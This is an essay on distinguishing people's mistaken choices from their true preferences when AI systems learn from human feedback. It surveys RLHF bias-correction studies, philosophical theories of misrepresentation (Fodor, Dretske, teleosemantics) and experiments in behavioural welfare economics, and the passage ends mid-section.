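The questions came from datasets that psychologists and computer scientists had built to provoke biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who chose the biased answer more often than not, trained reward models on their labels, and used those reward models to train the language model Mistral-7B. They then counted how often Mistral-7B gave the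 dataset's unbiased answer.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The collapse in the middle column is what the Boltzmann rule predicts when most of the labels favour the biased answer. Adjusting β prevents this by giving most of those labels little or no weight. The method works only for biases that the judging model can recognise. On the 21 kinds of bias where the judging model's accuracy was above 85 per cent, the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where the judging model was close to guessing, the trained model barely improved.

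Horter and colleagues treat the dataset's unbiased answer as the true preference, reasoning that people would arrive at it if they deliberated. This is easy to accept for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer regardless of what anyone wants. The reasoning is less secure for the sunk-cost fallacy, which is also in their data. Someone who sits through a bad play because she paid for the ticket may be making a mistake, or she may care about finishing what she starts. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, and they defend the practice by limiting it to situations where psychologists have long documented irrational choices. This defence assumes that the psychologists' findings are right about the particular person choosing.

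Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study a different source of error, annotators' beliefs about the system they are training. Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a self-driving car, one taking a short road along a cliff and the other a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if training will produce a car that sometimes swerves, a vote for the cliff road could help cause it to drive off the cliff.

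They tested this in a simulated grid world with cliffs, where the programmer had fixed the rewards. They varied how often the trained agent moved at random and how often the simulated annotators believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, feedback from annotators who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, against 3.47 for annotators who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with annotators who knew this and −8.45 with annotators who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best returns, but when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, annotators who expected no random moves did better than those who knew the true rate.

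Dandekar and colleagues then asked three groups of people to compare 15 pairs of clips. Beforehand, one group watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a car driving badly, and the third saw no video. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, each group had 46 people. Those who had watched the bad driver chose the cautious clip more often than those who had watched the good one, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

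The human experiment shows that beliefs about the car affect people's votes, but it wasn't designed to show which votes were wrong. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads annotators to give the labels that train the best-performing agent. By that standard, a person can report exactly which clip she likes better and still give the wrong label. In the grid world, the programmer specified how to weigh time against safety, but applying the standard to real drivers would require knowing how they weigh the two.

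### Planner or utility

Real people have no programmed reward function that their choices can be checked against for mistakes, so the designer has to decide which influences on their behaviour are biases and which are part of what they want. The same influence can often be modelled mathematically as either one.

One of the biases in *Human irrationality* makes people feel losses more strongly than gains. A gain of r counts as ln(1 + r), and a loss of the same size counts as −c ln(1 + r). A coin toss that wins £20 or loses £10 pays £5 on average, but if c is 2, a person with this bias values it at about −0.88 and refuses it. *Human irrationality* classes this as an irrationality, but also notes that it is equivalent to planning perfectly with a different reward function. She refuses the same bets whether the formula describes her planning, in which case refusing is a mistake, or her utilities,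 in which case she is sensibly avoiding something she dislikes.

A designer can also put hyperbolic discounting in either the planner or the utilities. Evans and colleagues put it in the planner, which makes the walker's donut a mistake, since the cafe has more undiscounted utility. If the designer put delay into the utilities instead, then at the donut shop's door the walker would prefer a donut now to a better lunch later, so choosing the donut would not be a mistake. She would still have made a mistake earlier, because she misjudged what she would want and walked further than she needed to.

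Her abandoned plan shows that her ranking at the start conflicts with her ranking at the door, but it doesn't show which one is mistaken. Evans and colleagues side with the walker at the start by defining her preference as undiscounted utility, which makes the donut the mistake. Their definition also applies to people who never abandon a plan. Suppose a man would always rather have £100 than £110 a year later, whether the choice concerns this year or ten years from now. Economists would normally call him impatient rather than mistaken, but by the standard of undiscounted utility he makes a mistake every time.

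The dependence on the designer is especially clear for ordinary discounting. *Human irrationality* gives each artificial world a discount rate and counts a person as short-sighted if she discounts more heavily than that. In the ten-state worlds the rate was 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value. For someone who discounts at 0.9, the reward keeps only 12 per cent, and the study counts her as biased. If the designer had set the world's rate at 0.9, she would have been fully rational in making the same choices. The smoker who wishes to quit also gives the distant future little weight, but nobody has specified the rate at which she should discount it.

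## Causal dependence, learning history and biological function as tests for mistakes

A designer who can't tell whether an influence belongs in the planner or in the utilities needs some further fact about the person. Philosophers have proposed several such facts to distinguish a symbol's meaning from its misuse. Fodor looked at how the causes of a symbol depend on one another, Dretske at how the thinker learned it, and later writers at what evolution or learning had selected it to do. Most of them were writing about thoughts, so their proposals need some adapting before they can test for mistaken choices.

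### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem is that a cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the symbol, badly lit cows would stop too, because she takes them for horses. If she got better glasses and cows stopped causing it, horses would carry on as before. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a symbol means *horse* if three conditions hold:

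1. It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because horses do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single moment, so that breaking the link with horses would instantly break the other links.

Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean *food*. The third condition makes this past dependence on food irrelevant.

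The shopper has a disposition to take decaf in good light and another to take regular in dim light. If the shop hung a lamp over the shelf, she would take decaf on the trips when she now takes regular, and her purchases in good light would not change.

The lamp is not enough to show that the regular tins were mistakes. The man who eats soup in winter and salad in summer might go back to soup if someone cooled the canteen in August, but his summer salads were not mistakes. They don't depend on his taste for soup, since he would still eat salad in summer if he went off soup. The shopper's dim-light purchases do depend on her taste for decaf, because if she went off decaf, mistaking a tin for decaf would give her no reason to pick it up. This difference doesn't show up in their identical records.

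Nobody can remove one of the shopper's tastes to see how her choices change, but someone could send her to buy different items in dim light and see how her purchases vary with what she is trying to buy.

| What happens in dim light | Sent for decaf, she mostly brings | Sent for regular, she mostly brings |
|---|---|---|
| She takes each tin for the other | Regular | Decaf |
| She takes the nearest tin, which is regular | Regular | Regular |
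| She can tell the tins apart and likes regular in dim light | Decaf | Regular |

The errands distinguish all three explanations, provided she shops for other people the way she shops for herself. But only the first row clearly fits Fodor's condition. In the second row, her own dim-light purchases would stay the same if she came to prefer regular, but would stop if she gave up coffee. So we can't tell whether they depend on her taste for decaf until we specify how she loses it.

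### Objections to asymmetric dependence

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raises the general form of this problem in *A Theory of Reference*. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor's account requires that cats would still make people say it even if the pictures didn't. Putnam suggests that if the pictures had no such effect, perhaps most people would have no idea what cats look like. In that case cats wouldn't make them say "cat" either, and the dependence would run both ways. He adds that Fodor could reply that the law is only that cats *sometimes* cause the word, which would still hold because biologists would still recognise a cat.

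Putnam thinks the word "soldier" is a harder case for Fodor. People who pretend to be soldiers also cause uses of the word. If they stopped causing them, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop causing them too. Fodor could instead imagine a world where everyone is infallible at spotting impostors, but Putnam objects that such a world is extremely far from ours.

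A designer can avoid some of this by specifying the change, for example by printing raised letters on the tins, and observing what the shopper does. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* similarly argues that the laws in Fodor's theory must show the required dependence in actual cases, not only in hypothetical ones. The designer still has to decide which changes to try. A drug that put the shopper off coffee would end both her good-light and dim-light purchases, but we would reject it as a test because it changes her preferences, which the test was supposed to identify.

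Several critics accuse Fodor of a similar circularity. They ask why foxes should set off a pattern of neural firing only because dogs do. The natural answer is that the pattern means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs. But then the meaning explains the dependence, whereas on Fodor's theory the dependence should explain the meaning. Similarly, the shopper's dim-light purchases presumably depend on her taste for decaf *because* she wants decaf. If so, her preference can't consist in that dependence. The dependence can still be good evidence of her preference, which may be all an engineer needs.

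Fodor's condition also tends to favour appearances over things. Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the decaf tin overnight. The shopper then reaches for whatever has the old look, so her taking decaf depended on her taking tins with that look, and not the reverse. Fodor discussed the same difficulty for dogs and the images they cast on the retina, and argued on two grounds that his theory doesn't turn thoughts about dogs into thoughts about those images. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes his reasoning. The shopper would probably learn the new design within a few trips, which would be good evidence that she was after the coffee. But this evidence comes from how her habits develop over time, and Fodor's third condition seems to exclude evidence of that kind.

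A different problem is that the test misses slips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics pointed out in 1994 that an electrode in the brain could set off the neural pattern for *dog* whether or not dogs did, which violates the second condition. Similarly, if the shopper grabs a regular tin because someone jogs her elbow, her action doesn't depend on her taste for decaf, so the test doesn't count it as an error. The Boltzmann rule handles slips well, so a designer could model them as random noise and test for dependence only when a deviation keeps recurring.

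### The smoker who wants to quit

The smoker lights up every day, but she also buys nicotine patches and throws away half-full packets. If she stopped wishing to quit, she would smoke as much as ever, so her smoking doesn't depend on that wish. If a drug permanently removed her craving, she would stop buying patches, because she would have nothing left to give up. Since her attempts to quit depend on her smoking and not the reverse, the causal dependence test, applied literally, counts the attempts to quit as the errors.

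Perhaps this only shows that "wishing to quit" is the wrong description, and that she really wants to be healthy. She would still want that after the cure, but she would also still smoke if she stopped wanting it. Neither the wish nor the smoking then depends on the other, so the test is inconclusive.

Suppose instead that she smokes to calm down and would stop at once if anything else worked as well. Her smoking then depends asymmetrically on her wish to be calm, but this makes it a means and not an error. Similarly, a man who takes the bus only to get to work would still go to work if the buses stopped running, and he is not making a mistake by taking the bus.

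Fodor's condition separates the basic causes of a symbol from the derived ones. As with choices, the derived causes can produce correct uses as well as mistakes, but this does no harm when the condition is applied to thoughts. Asking someone what kind of animal Fido is makes her think of a dog only because dogs can cause that thought, and she makes no error in thinking it. For choices, we would also have to ask whether the derived choice achieves what it depends on. That would distinguish the man's bus, which gets him to work, from the shopper's tin of regular, which doesn't give her decaf. It still wouldn't make the smoker's cigarette a mistake, because the cigarette does calm her. Asymmetric dependence can identify choices in which someone takes one thing for another, but the smoker knows what she is smoking.

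### Dretske's learning period

According to Dretske's 1981 theory, which he summarised in 1983, a symbol's content depends on its history. Learning gives a structure in the brain the function of carrying a certain kind of information, and that information is its content. For example, a child learns to recognise dogs by seeing real dogs in good light, with a teacher to correct her. The structure then means *dog*, so if a fox later activates it, she has a false belief.

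Applying this test to choices would mean finding out what a person came to prefer while she was learning and counting later departures as errors. Suppose the shopper spent a month trying labelled coffees and settled on decaf because she slept better. The test has an advantage over counting choices because every tin of regular she later takes in dim light would be an error, whether she takes 8 or 800.

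Abdel Sadek and colleagues look at learning from the other end. In their model, the early choices are the unreliable ones, and a person's preferences show more clearly as she improves. After each choice the person receives a reward and takes it into account, while an observer sees only what she chose. Besides the person who follows the Boltzmann rule with improving estimates, they study what is called a no-regret learner. Her regret after T choices is the reward she would have had from taking the best option every time, minus the reward she actually got:

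Regret(T) = T × R(best) − Σ_t R(a_t)

Here R(a_t) is the reward from her choice on occasion t. She is a no-regret learner if her regret stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose f(T) is the square root of T and choosing the wrong sort of film lowers her reward for the evening by 1. She can then choose the wrong sort on at most 10 of her first 100 evenings, and at most 100 of her first 10,000.

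An observer can find this person's favourite simply by assuming on each occasion that she likes best whatever she chose last time. The observer's loss on each guess equals her loss on her previous choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T), where the 1 covers the opening guess. If the right choice depends on the situation, the observer remembers her last choice in each situation, and the opening guess for each one adds at most 1 to the total loss.

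But the observer may learn nothing else about her. Someone who orders tea every day has no regret, whether tea is the only drink she likes or she likes all drinks equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that for any method the observer uses, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated utilities grows in proportion to T. They add that knowing only the best option might not be very useful in practice, since one may want a reward function that still leads to the right behaviour in a new setting.

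The Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never entirely stops choosing the worse options. If the total error in her estimates grows like the square root of T, the observer's total error grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The count starts only once she has tried every option, and the guarantee weakens if she tries some of them very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error but do not prove them.

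All these guarantees assume that the person gets better at choosing what she wants, and the paper doesn't test whether people do. The shopper in dim light doesn't improve, so her regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of trips. An observer who mistook her for a no-regret learner, and kept track of the light, would usually conclude from her last dim-light purchase that regular was best in dim light.

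The smoker's history doesn't make her any easier to classify. Each cigarette relieved a craving, and over the years she learned to smoke more regularly. On Dretske's approach, smoking looks like what she learned to want, and the days she doesn't smoke look like deviations. An observer who expects her choices to improve over time would reach the same conclusion, because they would take her settled habit as the best evidence of her preference.

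### When learning is over

Fodor objected in 1984 that Dretske had no principled way to say when learning stops. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and perhaps people never stop learning. Choices raise the same problem. If a woman watches 60 romantic comedies one year and 60 thrillers the next, it is unclear when, or whether, her learning stopped.

| Account of her two years | Comedies | Thrillers |
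|---|---|---|
| She finished learning in the first year | Preferred | Mistakes |
| She was still learning in the first year | Mistakes | Preferred |
| Her tastes changed | Preferred at the time | Preferred at the time |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't need a date on which learning ends, because their guarantees cover a running total of regret. They rule out the last row by assuming that the true reward function never changes. But an observer can't tell how close the woman is to choosing well without knowing her regret so far, and calculating that requires knowing what she likes. The guarantee that regret "grows more slowly than T" also describes the long run, so no finite record can contradict it.

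Fodor also asked what would have happened if the child had met a fox on the last day of her training. She would have thought "dog" then too, so one could say that her lessons taught her to recognise dogs or foxes. To say that they were lessons only about dogs, we would have to appeal to what the teacher meant to teach, which a naturalistic theory can't do. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, also concludes that Dretske's account fails to get from natural relations to the kind of content beliefs have.

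The shopper had no teacher who knew what she liked, but she could learn from the consequences of her choices. If a coffee keeps her awake, that is evidence against choosing it, regardless of what anyone intended. Applying this test would therefore require a record that starts early and includes what happened after each choice. If the film viewer was already turning comedies off halfway through in her first week, she was probably still finding out what she liked. If she watched them to the end for a year before she began turning them off, her taste more likely changed.

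Even a complete record of the smoker's learning history would not settle whether her smoking is a mistake. A cigarette brings relief within minutes and a cough after some years. She formed the habit mostly in response to the relief, but she resolves to quit because of the cough. Someone would still have to decide which consequence taught her what she wants and which merely influenced her.

### What a mechanism is for

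Teleological theories of content rely on the biological notion of function. Roughly, the function of a body part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so. A thing can therefore have a function that it rarely or never performs.

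This makes function attractive for identifying frequent mistakes. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run up trees when one of them gives the leopard alarm. On his view, the call means *leopard* because running up a tree helps the monkeys survive when there is a leopard. Even if nine calls in ten are false alarms, the call still means *leopard* as long as the tenth saves enough monkeys, and the other nine are errors.

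Papineau's theory also covers desires, so it comes closest to covering preferences. It holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it, whether through evolution or through an individual's learning from reward. Suppose the shopper kept buying decaf because she was rewarded with a good night's sleep. The function of her desire is then to get her decaf, and the 80 regular tins are failures even though they outnumber the successes four to one.

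Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory adds a measurable requirement. A representational system must produce its outcome *robustly*, which means across a range of inputs and conditions. If the shop moved the decaf to another aisle, the shopper would look for it, read the labels or ask an assistant. If it moved the regular tins away from where her hand goes first in the dark, she presumably wouldn't go after them. Her behaviour is organised around getting decaf, not regular, and a researcher could find this out by rearranging the shelves. The smoker pursues both smoking and quitting robustly. She will go out in the rain for cigarettes, and she will also try patches, gum and a bet with her sister to stop.

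Biological function requires some past success. Critics of Papineau give the example of a man who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia, a kind of desire that has never helped or rewarded anyone. Papineau could reply that the man combines familiar concepts that got their contents from older desires. Mendelovici also raises her objection about reliable misrepresentation against theories of this kind.

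### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor imagines a frog living where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were then equally useful to the frog's ancestors, so we can describe the function of its detector either way. If the frog now snaps at a dangled bead, it has made a mistake if the detector is for flies, but not if it is for small, dark, moving things. Appealing to function therefore leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, because we still have to determine what the function is.

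Dretske gave a similar example in 1986. Some sea bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly. Dretske first proposed that an animal can misrepresent something only if it can learn new ways to detect it, though he later appears to have dropped this as a general requirement. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails in a way that points towards a better theory.

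The main theories give definite but different answers about the frog. Ruth Millikan's theory says the frog represents food, because food has to be present for its tongue-snapping system to do its job in the way that worked for its ancestors. Karen Neander thinks the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system evolved to respond to. The visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. Others, like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think there may be no determinate answer in cases like this and see no harm in that.

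Under Neander's approach, a researcher would vary the size, colour and movement of a target to see what the frog responds to, and would also consider evidence about the frog's ancestors. Millikan's approach relies more heavily on what the response achieved in the past. A designer who used function to classify human choices would first have to choose between these approaches, and she could not do so by experimenting on the frog.

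### A taste for sugar

A common account is that people like sweet things because sweetness was a sign of energy when food was scarce. Suppose this is right, and that a woman who has decided to eat less sugar orders a diet lemonade. If the function of her taste for sweetness is to get her sweet things, it has succeeded. If its function is to get her energy, the sweetener has misdirected it, much as the bar magnet misdirects the bacteria. Her order was then a mistake, even though she chose the diet version because it contains no sugar. The next day she gives in and eats a slice of cake, which is sweet and supplies energy. Her taste has done its job on either description, but most people would say that if either choice was a mistake, it was the cake.

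One could instead say that a taste for sugar exists for its later effects, which are to help people survive and reproduce. Eating too much cake would then count as a failure, but so would using contraception, and so would eating dessert at ninety because one would rather enjoy lunch than live another month. Critics have raised the same problem for Papineau, because a desire for food leads in turn to movements, a meal, nutrients and better chances of reproducing. He answers that the desire's content is its most immediate effect at a certain level of analysis, which excludes the later ones. For a taste for sugar, that effect would presumably be eating something sweet.

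Even if Papineau is right, each desire has its own function, and these functions don't rank the desires. Eating the cake satisfies the woman's taste for sugar but frustrates her wish to cut down. We could know what both desires are for and still not know which option she ranks higher, or therefore whether eating the cake was a mistake.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures, the kimu, that show how far what an animal wants can diverge from what evolution selected for. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk happily towards it. On Millikan's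 theory, their brain state represents a place free of snorf, so they are making an error. Pietroski thinks they simply want to see red and have found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander's theory also implies that the state represents red.

Millikan's defenders reply that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But the kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. A machine built to give them what they prefer would do badly if it kept them in a safe, grey field. It should also keep them away from the flag, but because they would presumably rather not be eaten, not because of how they evolved.

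Judging by evolved function, one might reach the expected verdict that the smoker is mistaken. One could argue that her craving is a kind of malfunction, because nicotine exploits a reward system that evolved for other purposes. But the same argument would count a contented smoker who has never wished to stop as mistaken too, so it doesn't depend on whether a smoker wants to quit.

### Whether function is a norm

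Saying that the gland or the detector malfunctions implies that it is *supposed* to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of teleological theories generally hold that such functional norms are descriptive, not prescriptive, and that a function doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do without further premises. If a taste for sugar is for getting energy, it doesn't follow that the woman ought to have ordered the ordinary lemonade.

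On this understanding, function is a non-normative fact about the past, though it may be hard to establish. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by accident. Swampman has no history, so on the standard account his parts have no functions. A copy of the shopper made in the same way would buy the same tins in the same light, but none of her purchases would be a mistake. Some philosophers avoid this result by defining function in terms of what *would* help the organism, but an organism's fitness, like its history, can diverge from what it wants.

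Function is purely descriptive, so a mechanism's failure does not by itself show that the person has made a mistake. We must also assume that she prefers what the mechanism is for. This assumption seems harmless for the shopper, whose desire for decaf grew out of her own experience of drinking it. It is false for the woman with the diet lemonade, and we can tell only because we already have some idea of what she wants.

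## The chooser's own corrections as a test for mistakes

One proposal is that a choice is a mistake if the person would withdraw it on noticing something she had missed. The simplest way to find out whether the shopper wanted regular coffee is to show her the label. If she then puts the tin back, picking it up was a mistake on this proposal. Whether she would put it back looks like a non-normative fact, because it is only a fact about what else she is disposed to do.

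The proposal separates some cases that the counts could not. The shopper would put back most of her dim-light tins, but the man who eats salad in summer would keep his salad however clearly someone labelled it. If both couriers learn that the river road takes 19 minutes and the hill road 12, the first changes course, while the one with stiff knees says he doesn't mind and rides on.

The phrase "something she had missed" needs limits, though. A woman who turned down a raffle ticket would take back her refusal if she learned that the ticket had won, but refusing it wasn't a mistake. Economists have mostly studied a narrower case, in which people notice that their choices conflict with each other or with a rule they accept.

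### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was working out a theory of rational choice. This invented version uses smaller sums. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the option chosen determines what the ticket pays.

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
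| First choice, safe | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| First choice, risky | £30 | £0 | £20 |
| Second choice, safe | £20 | £20 | £0 |
| Second choice, risky | £30 | £0 | £0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees £20, and the risky one in the second. Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this. Within each choice, tickets 26–100 pay the same under either option, so they shouldn't affect the decision. On the other tickets, each option pays the same in the second choice as in the first. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage broke his own principle and then convinced himself that he had made an error.

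Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people choices like these, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but economists in Germany recently repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who first broke the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who first obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The total number breaking the principle therefore rose only from 60 to 61.

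If a withdrawn choice is a mistake, 32 people broke the principle by mistake and 33 obeyed it by mistake. Both could be true, since people can want different things. But each person read only the argument against their own choices, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds again after reading the opposing argument.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid lecturing people by letting them choose the standard for judging their own choices. They say a person has made a mistake if her choices violate a rule and she would not let the violation stand after fully understanding the rule and her choices. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first read six rules from decision theory, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, a participant could let it make a later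 choice for her or make that choice herself. Either decision could affect what she earned.

About 85 per cent of participants endorsed each rule. To check that people weren't agreeing with everything, the experimenters also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". About 11 per cent endorsed the reversed rules. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which previous researchers had used to provoke violations. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

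Finally, the experimenters showed each participant every conflict between her choices and a rule she had endorsed. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the same way between the same two lotteries | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
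| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer a lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

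In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that still left a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 per cent as mistaken choices and the 13 per cent as mistaken endorsements. The 37 per cent are harder to classify under this proposal. These people may have been tired, may not have understood the explanation, or may have liked the rule in general but not in that instance. There is some evidence of tiredness from a version where keeping a choice for oneself cost a dollar, in which people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts alone and 65 per cent of their last.

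### Whether corrections last

If a revision reveals what someone wanted all along, she should make much the same revision on another day. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They could check this because 237 of the students came back two to four weeks later to take part again. The researchers presented the same investments in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student chose differently in two presentations, they showed her both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ.

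Among the students who came twice, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 per cent at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end. They revised 46 per cent of inconsistent pairs of choices. When asked, as a check, to reconsider pairs that were already consistent, they revised only 1.9 per cent, so being asked was not enough to make them change. But one kind of inconsistency, taking a different amount of risk depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, was about as common at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent).

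The corrections only partly lasted, and reconsidering made students more consistent within a session than between sessions. The average student had 1.1 sets of circular preferences at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 at the start of the second. Students' original choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time, and their revised choices 72.2 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because most students faced different sums in the second session, but even among those who faced the same sums, the revised choices agreed only 77.7 per cent of the time.

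The students attributed 45.7 per cent of their revisions to a mistake in their first choice. They attributed another 38.4 per cent to a change in what they wanted, brought about by answering the questions. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this second explanation to mean that the students came to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, it means that the first choice matched what the student wanted at the time, so it was not a mistake.

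### New tests in 2026

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the rules, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six: the rule about choosing from A, B and C, and the rule against circular preferences. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. If so, refusing to revise a choice doesn't show that it was correct.

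In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by changing the design. They dropped the reversed rules, which may have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison, and let everyone revise, including people who had not endorsed a rule. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one choice, both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second a 38 per cent chance. The first is better by the rule about prize levels. But on 20 of the 100 tickets, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30, so someone who hates the regret of missing the larger prize may prefer the second.

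Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up following and endorsing the rule, and intentional if she ends up doing neither. Roughly 70 per cent of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. The share of mistakes therefore depends heavily on the lotteries and on how the experimenter arranges the revision, so none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often people's choices are mistaken in general.

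### From revisions to a measure of welfare

Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people from their choices while allowing that some choices are mistakes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a framework for this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never takes the second when the first is available. Before applying this standard, the economist may discard choices the person made while misunderstanding her options.

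The shopper sometimes takes decaf and sometimes takes regular, so at first neither counts as better for her. When she chooses in dim light, an economist can ask her which tin she is holding. If she says "decaf" and it is regular, the economist can discard that choice without knowing which coffee she prefers. On a strict reading, the 5 regular tins she took in good light would still prevent a ranking, unless the economist can show that she misread those too.

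A misunderstanding alone doesn't make a choice a mistake, since both couriers might wrongly say that the river road is quicker. In later work, Bernheim therefore also required that the person would choose differently if she understood. This adds a factual test to the original proposal and limits what she has to notice. It would not count the smoker's choices to smoke as mistakes, because she fully understands them. She sometimes smokes and sometimes refuses, so the framework doesn't rank the two.

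Köszegi and Rabin rely more on assumptions and less on asking the chooser. If we assume that a gambler cares only about money and not about which side of a coin wins it, his bets reveal what he believes about the coin. The economist can compare those beliefs with the real odds and count bets based on false beliefs as mistakes. The gambler needn't revise anything, but the method works only if we are right about what he cares about.

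### The inner rational agent

Economists who correct choices in this way often describe the result as the person's true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes of attention, memory and self-control. Removing these mistakes is supposed to uncover the agent's consistent preferences, but Infante and his colleagues argue that psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists.

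Suppose a man orders curry if he smells curry as he enters the canteen, and pie if he smells pie. He knows what both dishes are and has made no error of reasoning. An economist who insists that he has one true preference between them has to count some of his lunches as mistakes. But if we ask the man, he may say that he wanted whatever smelled good and would not change any of his choices.

Bernheim replies that his framework doesn't need an inner agent. People may form preferences only when they have to choose, and may form different ones in different settings. The economist discards a choice only if the person misunderstood the facts, and if the remaining choices conflict, the framework leaves those options unranked. This seems to answer the objection, but it also means the framework often doesn't identify which option is better.

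The objection applies more directly to one analysis by Benjamin and colleagues, in which they assume that each student has a single consistent attitude to risk and treat every departure from it as a response error. They defend such assumptions by citing the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that an underlying preference can be a useful account of what matters to a person even if no such preference exists inside her. She can accept or dispute that account. Her acceptance is therefore very important, so it matters whether she can also be wrong about what she accepts.

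### When the revision is the mistake

A revision is another choice, and people can make it carelessly or under pressure. In the laboratory, when people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they changed their choices to fit an ordinary rule 79 per cent of the time but a reversed rule only 36 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply obeying any rule they were shown.

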